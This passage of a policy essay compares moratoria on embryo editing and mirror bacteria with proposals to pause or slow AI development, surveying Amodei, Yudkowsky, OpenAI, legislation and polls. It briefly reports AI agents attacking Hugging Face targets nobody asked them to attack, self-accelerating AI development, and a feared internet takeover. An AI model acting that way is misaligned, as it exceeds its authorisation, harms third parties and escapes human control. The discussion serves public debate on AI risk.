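Nature News' *Bioethics accused of doing more harm than good* (2015) reported that many bioethicists disagreed. One reply, in The Conversation's *Bioethics is a moral imperative*, complained that scientists like Pinker were treating their scientific authority as if it extended to ethics. This doesn't address his point about delay, which is correct whenever a needless rule holds up a treatment that works.

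The proposed moratorium that Pinker objected to applied to embryos that would become babies, and researchers remained free to edit the cells of living patients. In 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first CRISPR treatment, for sickle cell disease, while its ban on trials of edited embryos was in force. Pinker's complaint is therefore much stronger against slow approval of ordinary clinical trials than against the moratorium.

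### The edited babies and the calls to wait

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV by disabling a gene that the virus uses to enter cells. Their father had HIV, but fertility treatment could already prevent a man from passing on the virus, so the twins had little to gain. CRISPR can also cut DNA in the wrong place, and the twins would pass any mistake on to their own children. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison.

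Four months later, the geneticist Eric Lander and seventeen colleagues called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on using edited eggs, sperm or embryos to make babies. They suggested that every country rule this out for perhaps five years. After that, a country could approve a particular use if it gave about two years' notice, consulted others, justified the decision publicly and had broad agreement at home. Laboratory research could continue throughout. The end date and the conditions for going ahead would have made the halt less likely to become permanent.

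Some supporters of the germline moratorium hoped it would become permanent. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Moratorium on Germline Gains Momentum* endorsed the call and predicted that careful deliberation would lead to a permanent ban, although it acknowledged Lander's insistence that a moratorium was not the goal. As on Kass's Council, people who wanted more time to think sided with people who had already made up their minds.

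BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* describes disagreement among researchers over a proposed five-year moratorium, which Francis Collins, the director of the US National Institutes of Health, supported. Much of the disagreement was over whether a moratorium would work better than detailed rules. Governments never jointly adopted it. Instead, the US academies of science and medicine and the Royal Society published a list of conditions in 2020, under which germline editing should first be limited to couples who could not otherwise have a healthy child of their own.

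In May 2025, three cell and gene therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable genome editing. Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) describes the technique as too risky and ethically fraught for clinical use. The organisations estimated that research into the risks would take much more than a decade. They repeated their position that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), after news reports about companies entering the field. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, defended the ten-year figure, arguing that there is little medical need, safety is unproven and the ethical questions are unsettled.

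These organisations represent people who develop treatments, so it would be odd to accuse them of indifference to patients. They also have an interest in distancing their work from a scandal. The biologist Robin Lovell-Badge, who thinks the technique may eventually help some families, told NPR that a company that moved too fast could make a mistake and set the field back (*This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, 2026).

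### What the companies promise, and to whom

At least three American companies took up embryo editing in 2025. Preventive, in San Francisco, raised $30 million from backers including Sam Altman and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. Bootstrap Bio shut down late in 2025. Manhattan Genomics shut down in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics.

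Tie told NPR that hundreds of millions of people have inherited diseases. She argued that if editing can be proved safe and can help them, it is "unethical to not pursue this research". Nicole and Asaf Ezra donated embryos to her company and invested in it. Nicole has a mutation that causes growths in the bowel, which become cancerous if doctors don't remove them. She lost most of her large intestine at thirteen. After several rounds of IVF, the couple obtained one embryo without the mutation, but the pregnancy ended in miscarriage.

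Families like the Ezras would lose something real under a ban, but there are far fewer of them than Tie's figure suggests. Editing an embryo does nothing for the hundreds of millions who are already ill. Most couples at risk can have several embryos tested and a healthy one implanted. Couples need editing most when all their embryos would inherit the disease, usually because both parents have it. Undark's *Advocacy Groups Express Mixed Views on Embryo Editing* (2026) and an earlier Undark article (2026) give several estimates.

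| Who might use embryo editing | Estimate |
|---|---|
| US births a year to couples whose every embryo would be affected | Fewer than 12 |
| US births a year, including couples for whom testing is too difficult | Fewer than 100 |
| US embryos a year, if 2.6% of high-risk couples used IVF and all chose editing | Over 100 |
| US embryos a year, if every high-risk couple used IVF and editing | Over 2,500 |
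| Couples in India certain to pass on beta thalassaemia | Up to 200 |
| Couples in sub-Saharan Africa certain to pass on sickle cell disease | Possibly thousands |

*The first two rows come from a 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, the next two from a 2025 paper by Tie's team on four diseases, and the last two from the academies' 2020 report.*

Patients' organisations have not made the companies' argument. None of those that Undark asked had funded research on embryo editing. Pat Furlong, who founded a muscular dystrophy charity after the disease killed both her sons, said she would have used embryo editing "in a heartbeat", but that her charity's priority is people living today. Edward Ivy, a doctor with sickle cell disease, said he would be willing to have a child with the condition.

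It is also unclear who benefits. When parents test their embryos and choose a healthy one, the child who is born is a different person from the one who would have been ill. Editing could in principle cure the same individual, which makes it look more like medicine on the person-affecting view. But if the parents would never have implanted the embryo unedited, it would not have become a sick child. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British research centre, compared embryo editing to infertility treatment for this reason. A ban mainly takes away the parents' chance to have a healthy child who is genetically theirs.

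Since the medical need is so small, some enthusiasts say openly that their goal is enhancement rather than preventing disease. Max Berry, a biologist who co-founded the company Nucleostream, told a meeting in Berkeley in 2025 that starting with disease had no real benefit. His slide stated that germline modification, meaning changes that descendants inherit, "is Only for Enhancement". At the same meeting, the physicist Stephen Hsu predicted that historians would remember the event as the moment when humans took control of their own evolution, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. Armstrong has also written of accelerating human evolution. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the meeting's organisers, hoped that a more intelligent generation could keep AI from destroying humanity, which is an argument for enhancement based on survival.

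Tie denies any interest in enhancement, but Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at Berkeley, doubts that the companies are being honest about their motives. Berry doesn't speak for Tie or for Preventive, so his slide doesn't prove what they intend. Still, the public case relies on helping patients, while much of the excitement comes from the hope of better humans, which is further from being realised. Many genes each have a small effect on intelligence, and experts doubt that editing could change it much. A ten-year halt would postpone enhancements that nobody yet knows how to make.

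### Where the law stands

Laws in 70 countries forbid heritable editing, according to Hunt (2026), in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, even though new techniques that change a single letter of DNA have made it much more precise. China and Japan have tightened their rules since the twins were born, while the United States has kept a restriction it already had:

- **China** amended its criminal code to cover anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo, as BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* reports.
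- **Japan** passed a law on 17 July 2026 with penalties of up to ten years in prison, a fine of ten million yen, or both, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*. It takes effect in July 2027. UA.News reports that basic research remains legal under government supervision, and quotes the bioethicist Tsutomu Sawai as saying that new evidence on safety could justify revisiting the ban.
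- **The United States** has no criminal law on the subject, but its regulator may not consider a trial.

The American ban began as a clause in the FDA's budget. *US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing* (Reardon, 2015) described the original proposal, and Congress has renewed the clause every year since. According to FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, the current wording bars the FDA from spending money to receive applications to test treatments that involve an embryo with a heritable genetic modification, and prevents any such application from taking effect. The House Appropriations Committee's spending bill for 2027 includes the clause. Senators released their own version on 10 November 2026. Federal funding runs out on 11 December, and Holland & Knight (2026) expected Congress to pass a short extension into the new year, which would normally keep existing clauses in force.

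This halt lasts only a year unless Congress renews it each autumn, yet it has been in place for more than a decade. A House subcommittee left the clause out in 2019, but the full committee restored it within weeks. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that it had "held a line" while people discuss whether the halt should be permanent, but that the discussion has a long way to go. This looks like the procrastination that Bostrom described, in which a temporary ban continues because nobody decides to end it or make it permanent.

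The clause also prevents American doctors from offering mitochondrial donation, which is more useful than editing babies. In this technique, doctors replace faulty DNA outside the cell's nucleus with a donor's, and the FDA counts that as a heritable modification. Britain legalised it in 2015, and by July 2025 doctors there had reported eight births to women at high risk of passing on serious disease. These few families who wanted healthy children give critics of the American ban a better example than any the editing companies can offer.

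Opponents of embryo editing usually accept the argument about patients but try to limit its scope. Senator John Cornyn wrote to the US health secretary to object to Preventive's plans. In that letter, *Sen. Cornyn Letter to HHS on Embryonic Gene Editing* (2025), he also praised gene therapy for children and adults with sickle cell disease and cancer.

### Mirror life, which few people defended

The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves. Natural proteins are built from left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would have the opposite handedness. Nobody has made one, and *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives estimates of ten to fifty years before anyone could.

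In December 2024, thirty-eight scientists, including two Nobel laureates, argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural bacteria (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid et al., 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). They reasoned that immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, and so might fail to notice a mirror germ or break it down. They also reasoned that the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check could not infect or digest it. If it found enough nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images, it might spread through people, animals, plants and ecosystems, and nobody could remove it.

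Some of these scientists were giving up their own project. Kate Adamala and Michael Kay had hoped to help create mirror life, and the group included recipients of a 2019 US government grant of $3 million to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. They asked for a halt with no end date, saying that research aimed at creating mirror bacteria should not go ahead unless evidence emerges that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous, as Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports.

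This is much like the relinquishment Joy proposed. Under More's principle, it should have been controversial, because the danger is entirely hypothetical and the scientists placed the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed. Yet few people complained that humanity was giving up a great good.

The most likely explanation is that the halt gives up so little. Science Media Centre Spain's *More than thirty scientists warn in Science* (2024) mentions that mirror organisms could be useful because they resist biological decay. A mirror-image drug, for instance, might last longer in the body. But chemists can already build small mirror molecules without a living mirror cell, so most of the medical benefit doesn't require creating the organism. No patients were waiting for mirror bacteria, and no transhumanist had suggested that posthuman life required them. The warning also came from the scientists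 with the most to lose professionally, which made it difficult to accuse them of technophobia.

There was more disagreement about restricting research with potential benefits. A 2025 comment in Nature describes divergent views on whether to restrict research on mirror molecules as well as mirror organisms, and calls for carefully weighing the pros and cons of both. A ban on the molecules could deprive patients of new drugs, so the argument about untreated disease applies here too.

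Mirror life shows that scientists will renounce a technology early, without pressure from a rival and before any disaster, when the danger is enormous and they can get most of the benefits another way. It is a poor guide to cases where the danger and the benefit come from the same thing. Kurzweil's narrow form of relinquishment works here because scientists can make mirror drugs without making mirror bacteria. If mirror bacteria had been the only known treatment for ageing, the same thirty-eight scientists would probably have met much more resistance, and some of them might not have signed.

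## How the argument is used for and against pausing AI

Superintelligence is a harder case than mirror bacteria, because the abilities that might let it cure ageing are much the same as those that might let it overpower humanity. Many people on every side of the dispute about pausing AI expect a vastly better future if AI development goes well. They disagree about how likely disaster is, whether anyone can hold back while others continue, and whether a halt would ever end.

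### Andreessen and the accelerationists

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen wrote that any deceleration of AI would lead to deaths, and compared slowing it to murder. He listed "existential risk" and the precautionary principle among the ideas he thought had demoralised society. But he denied being a utopian, and titled one section "Not Utopia, But Close Enough".

His case relies on very little of the transhumanist argument. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published a few months earlier, he called the idea that AI might decide to kill everyone a category error, because a computer program isn't alive and doesn't want anything. If the risk is zero, premise 5 is easy to satisfy, and preventing a few thousand road deaths a year would be enough reason to hurry.

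The conclusion therefore depends heavily on his view of the risk. One percentage point of extinction risk means as many expected deaths as now occur in about sixteen months, so a two-year pause that lowered the risk by two points would save more lives than it lost, even if AI could have prevented every death in those two years. Recent evidence also counts against the idea that software is harmless because it has no desires. Whether or not OpenAI's agents have desires, in July 2026 they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

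Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022. *Forbes* later identified one of its founders, who wrote as "Beff Jezos", as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. According to the movement's founding notes, life and civilisation are processes that capture energy increasingly effectively, and people should help these processes along. The movement professes no special loyalty to biological life.

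That changes premise 1. Bostrom argued that posthuman life could be good for people alive today, by their own standards, whereas the e/acc notes place the value in the growth of intelligence itself. Someone who accepts the notes could regard a machine civilisation that replaced humanity as a success, which Bostrom would not. The notes also treat a physical tendency as a reason for action, but fire also captures energy and spreads, and nobody has a duty to help it. Many people who use the e/acc label probably don't hold this view and just want cheaper energy and fewer regulations.

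People who want the technology soon can still disagree about whether to slow down. The writer Venkatesh Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, summed up his position as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". An accelerationist could accept this if a serious accident would lead to a much longer halt than the pause that might have prevented it.

Others worry more about the regulators than about the delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who complained that proposals to slow AI include no way to control the officials who would enforce them, and that large companies would end up writing the rules. This objection doesn't depend on how good the future could be, and someone who thinks AI is very dangerous could share it.

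Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "We will only encourage superintelligence". He may not have meant what AI researchers mean by the word. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* points out that he had just ordered officials to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", because he thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake.

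### Amodei's case for building slowly

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave one of the most detailed recent accounts of what AI could achieve. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He thought it might eliminate most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. His account is a modest version of premise 1 because it relies mostly on health, which people already value. He also warned against treating AI as a prophecy of salvation.

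In January 2026, Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, wrote that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". He reasoned as follows:

1. The recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast.
2. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue.
3. Nobody could persuade those countries to stop, because the technology is worth so much and there is no good way to enforce an agreement.

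All three steps concern premise 4. If Amodei was right, a country that abstained would still face the technology's dangers and lose its influence over how others built it. He did think democracies could achieve "a slight moderation" by denying their rivals advanced chips to gain a lead of a few years, then using some of that lead to build more carefully.

By September, Amodei had gone further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He thought that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents that misbehaved as badly might be able to take over the whole internet.

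Amodei distinguished this "pacing" from a halt. Companies would continue to train models but would take enough time to make them safe, while outside evaluators checked their work. He still thought not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits", and he had personal reasons to care about delay. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

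He also explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he believed that one or two extra years of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. A late pause also does better in Bostrom's timing models, for much the same reason. However, governments need time too. They could have used a pause in 2023 to train inspectors and negotiate agreements, which doesn't require a dangerous model to study.

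A year or two is more than a slight moderation, so Amodei had changed his mind about how much slowing was worth attempting. But he had not found a way to make authoritarian countries stop. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the September essay, while Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei's pessimism in January therefore seems to have been more accurate about governments than about rival companies.

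Some of those companies were already asking for restraint. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs" seemed absurd given the stakes. The same week, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Coxon complained that companies were still racing while saying they wanted someone to stop the race.

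On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not develop it first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if he ever ceased to believe the third.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wanted Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that bound every relevant country and company. Amodei's answer would separate his worry about authoritarian states from his other reasons for opposing a pause, because a pause that included China would remove that worry. If he still opposed it, he would have to argue that the benefits are worth the remaining risk, which is premise 5. Mowshowitz also complained that Amodei hadn't explained why he thought Anthropic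 could build superintelligence safely, or how he would find out if it couldn't.

Amodei objected to people who treat building AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thought careful developers could make the risk very small. That is a fair objection to Bostrom's choice between launching now and never launching, but it doesn't favour speed. If careful work can reduce the risk, there is a reason to wait until that work is done, whereas waiting would achieve nothing if the risk were fixed. Amodei's optimism therefore supports a pause better than fatalism would, unless the work can keep up with development.

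### Anthropic's delay and what delays cost

Amodei announced in the same essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large body of data. He said the company wanted to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend), and that no incident had prompted the delay. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

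Anthropic also began testing a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). He hopes this would stop models from building their successors faster than people can study them.

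The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the effect. The postponement is so short because research would continue during the delay. A 14-day waiting period would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it in place, because it would apply repeatedly.

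These figures also give a rough idea of the benefits lost. If the delay is the same for useful and dangerous capabilities, and AI would otherwise have prevented every death in the world (about 170,000 a day), then the deaths during the delay are an upper limit on the lives lost to it. The last column shows how much the delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction to save that many of the people now alive.

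| Measure | Estimated delay | Most deaths it could cost | Reduction in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | 2–3 days | 340,000–510,000 | About 0.005 percentage points |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | About 4 weeks | 4.8 million | 0.06 points |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | 3.5–5 months | 18–26 million | 0.2–0.3 points |

*Delays are Lifland's medians. The first is for dangerous capabilities, and the others are for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.*

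The true death toll of a pause is probably far lower. Many people would die even without one, from accidents or from diseases that take years of clinical trials to cure, and researchers could keep using existing models to look for treatments during a pause. The figures also compare lives, not years of life. If superintelligence would let survivors live for 1,400 years, counting years would increase the losses from both extinction and delay, because extinction would take those years from everyone and delay would take them from those who died waiting. On the impersonal view, the loss from any of these delays is close to zero.

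Lifland wanted a longer waiting period than Amodei proposed, but even the 90-day version would be worthwhile for people alive today if it reduced the risk by a third of a percentage point. Someone who thinks the danger from AI is well above 10%, as Häggström does, should find a reduction of that size easy to believe, while anyone who puts the danger at one in a million should oppose the waiting period because there would be almost no risk to remove.

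Outsiders also can't easily check what Anthropic did. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. The company had already told investors in October that it had postponed a training run by more than a month. It listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November, and their price rose by about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines, though index funds also had to buy them that day. Tech Trenches still thinks the delay probably happened, because lying in a prospectus is risky. But rival companies have little reason to slow down in return for a pause they can't observe.

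### From a six-month pause to a permanent ban

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking companies to pause training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The signatories wanted developers to use the time to write shared safety rules and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused, but no major company paused.

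The letter ended by saying that humanity could "enjoy a flourishing future with AI", and asked for a long "AI summer" in which people would benefit from the systems they already had. Its signatories could accept premises 1 to 3, but they doubted premise 5 and thought a six-month pause was too short to forfeit anything important.

Eliezer Yudkowsky didn't sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In *Time* magazine, he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium and said that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre in an air strike. He and Nate Soares defended a ban at greater length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argued that developers grow AI systems through training and can't control what the systems end up pursuing, so a superintelligence would almost certainly have aims incompatible with human survival. They proposed barring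 anyone from owning more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and making it illegal to publish research on more efficient methods.

Yudkowsky came out of the transhumanist movement. He wrote for the extropians' mailing list in the 1990s, and in 2000 he co-founded an institute whose original purpose was to build superintelligence. He and Soares, who now runs that institute's successor, still hope to see it built. In 2022 Soares published an essay titled *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*. Yudkowsky and Soares suggested that people might first use biotechnology to make some humans much smarter, who could then work out how to build AI safely.

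They therefore agree with Bostrom that never building superintelligence would be a great loss. They disagree with Amodei on the factual question of whether anyone now knows how to build it without killing everyone. In 2023 Yudkowsky suggested that solving this problem could reasonably take thirty years or more. On the impersonal view, a thirty-year delay would sacrifice almost nothing. People alive today could lose a great deal by waiting, but if launching now would almost certainly kill them, those who would die during the delay lose little by it.

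Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal carries a much greater risk of a ban that never ends. They want governments to restrict research as well as the finished product, and the people deciding when to lift the ban might never be sure enough to do so, as Barnett warned about indefinite pauses. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a permanent ban is better than extinction, but this works only if the risk of extinction is as high as they believe. Someone who puts it at 10 per cent would need strong assurances that the ban would end.

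Lifland takes a position between theirs and Amodei's. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without losing. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he doubts a domestic slowdown will be enough. He and Amodei both want to avoid losing a race to an authoritarian state, but they disagree about how much time safety requires and whether to seek an agreement before or after slowing down.

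In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

The second condition is a version of the consent that Häggström wanted. The two conditions could make the ban very long, because either scientists or the public could keep it in place. Scientific consensus may be hard to reach, since nobody can observe a superintelligence before someone builds it, whereas climate scientists could study a world that already existed. The wording also let someone sign who wants superintelligence as soon as it is safe, as well as someone who expects the conditions never to be met and is glad of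 it.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further on 23 September 2026 with a bill to permanently ban superintelligence. The bill would also pause other advanced AI until a new federal department is running and has set clear rules, according to a summary titled *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". Sanders argued for a complete stop by comparing AI development to driving towards a cliff, where "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

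The summary defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. That is a much lower standard than transhumanists usually have in mind, and some present systems might already meet it. The sponsors' press release describes AI that *exceeds* human performance across *most* domains. A permanent ban based on the summary's definition could forfeit more, because it could forbid systems that might speed up ordinary medical research as well as those that might transform human life.

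Some of the bill's supporters don't seem to want it to last forever. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought that superintelligence might turn out wonderfully or terribly and said that "we shouldn't be playing such games". He refuses the gamble despite the possible benefits, much as Jonas would have. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, thought that a ban would be good "for the foreseeable future", a view that fits a law with a review date better than a permanent one.

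The bill has not become law. The Los Angeles Times said in September, when Republicans controlled Congress, that it was unlikely to pass. Democrats won both houses in November, but the president would still have to sign it.

| Proposal | Kind of halt | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Temporary | At least six months, with shared safety rules in place |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Indefinite, but not meant to be permanent | A reliable way to build superintelligence safely |
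| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Conditional | Scientific consensus and strong public support |
| Sanders and Casar, superintelligence | Permanent | Only repeal |
| Sanders and Casar, other advanced AI | Conditional | A working federal department with rules for reviewing models |
| Lifland | Conditional | High confidence in safety, or proof that China won't cooperate |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Temporary | Anthropic's own judgement, in January at the earliest |
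| Amodei's waiting period | Temporary, repeated for each major model | 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends it |

Only the permanent part of the bill conflicts directly with the view that never building the technology would be a catastrophe. Someone with that view could still support any other proposal in the table if they thought the halt would make success more likely and would really end.

### OpenAI on never building superintelligence

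A few hours after Amodei's November essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which departs from the older argument in a different way. They wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future to get it. They thought every leading developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

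OpenAI still believes in the benefits. Earlier in the year, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, imagined flourishing "at a level that is currently difficult to imagine", which is close to premise 1. The November statement also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". But if a company should under any circumstances choose never to build superintelligence, then never building it can't be the worst possible outcome.

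Bostrom would also prefer never building superintelligence to losing control of it if that meant extinction, though by his figures the two outcomes are almost equally bad. He would be more likely to disagree if people lost control and things went well. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI thinks that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system. If such a system ran a peaceful civilisation in which everyone was healthy and lived for a thousand years, many transhumanists would call that a success, or at least acceptable, whereas OpenAI's leaders say that they would rather have no superintelligence at all. Max More, who found mere survival inadequate, would probably have objected more strongly.

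OpenAI's position therefore adds human control to the list of goods that a utopia must contain. This may be reasonable to value, since a well-treated population that can't change its rulers has lost something important even if it never wants to change them. But OpenAI doesn't explain in the statement why control should outweigh every other good, including the lives of people who would die of old age without the technology.

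The preference is also weak evidence of how much risk OpenAI would take, because two companies could sincerely hold it and accept very different risks. Let a future with superintelligence under human control be worth 1, a future without human control 0, and a future without superintelligence v. OpenAI has said only that v is greater than 0. If its leaders judged by expected value, they should build whenever the chance of keeping control is greater than v. They could then accept a risk of losing control of just under 10 per cent if v is 0.9, or just under 99 per cent if v is 0.01.

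OpenAI proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with developers required to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the statement leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. OpenAI favours perplexity as the measure, which shows how well a model predicts text. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is difficult to compare between companies and misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning.

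These limits are relative to people, and Altman wrote that they could rise "as human capabilities grow". If so, enhancing human intelligence would be one way to make more powerful AI acceptable. This resembles the older transhumanist hope that people would become posthuman themselves rather than merely be looked after by machines. It also resembles the plan of Yudkowsky and Soares, who want smarter humans before anyone builds superintelligence.

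The statement is a large change from what OpenAI wrote in 2023. Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever then argued that the benefits were enormous, that building superintelligence became cheaper every year, and that stopping it would require something like a global surveillance regime, which might still fail. They concluded that developers had to get it right, as Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare* reports. In 2026 the company treats never building it as a serious option, which it did not in 2023, but it can promise only that OpenAI won't build it. If they were right in 2023 that others would, humanity would still be exposed to the harm even though OpenAI had not caused it.

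### What the public wants

Polls consistently show support for slowing down, although the level of support depends on how the question is worded. In spring 2023, YouGov told Americans about the technology leaders who had signed the open letter, and 69 per cent supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The research group Rethink Priorities used different wording and found 51 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against. In January 2025, YouGov polled British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI smarter than humans, and 60 per cent said they would support outlawing it.

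In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute released with its 2025 statement, 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Five per cent favoured fast development without regulation. The 64 per cent includes people who disagree about utopia. Those who want proof of safety first may look forward to superintelligence, but those who want it never built must think its benefits aren't worth having, or that nobody will ever make it safe.

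Gallup came closer to asking about a trade-off. In spring 2025, 80 per cent of Americans said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred the fastest possible development even with fewer rules. But the question did not specify any benefit that would be delayed. A person might accept a longer wait for a better chatbot but not for a cure for their mother's cancer. Someone might also accept some delay to AI in general but reject a permanent ban.

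Many people also doubt that the benefits will be large. In a Pew Research Center survey published in September 2025, 57 per cent of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high, while 25 per cent rated its benefits as high. Public support for a slowdown may therefore reflect disbelief in premise 1 as much as caution about premise 5. If people became convinced that AI would soon cure ageing, their answers could change considerably.

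In Bostrom's timing models, old people gain the most from faster AI development. Yet when Pew asked Americans in 2023 about the growing use of AI in daily life, 61 per cent of those aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 42 per cent of those under 30. Older people may not have been thinking about longer lives when they answered, or they may care more about the world their grandchildren will inherit than about living longer themselves.
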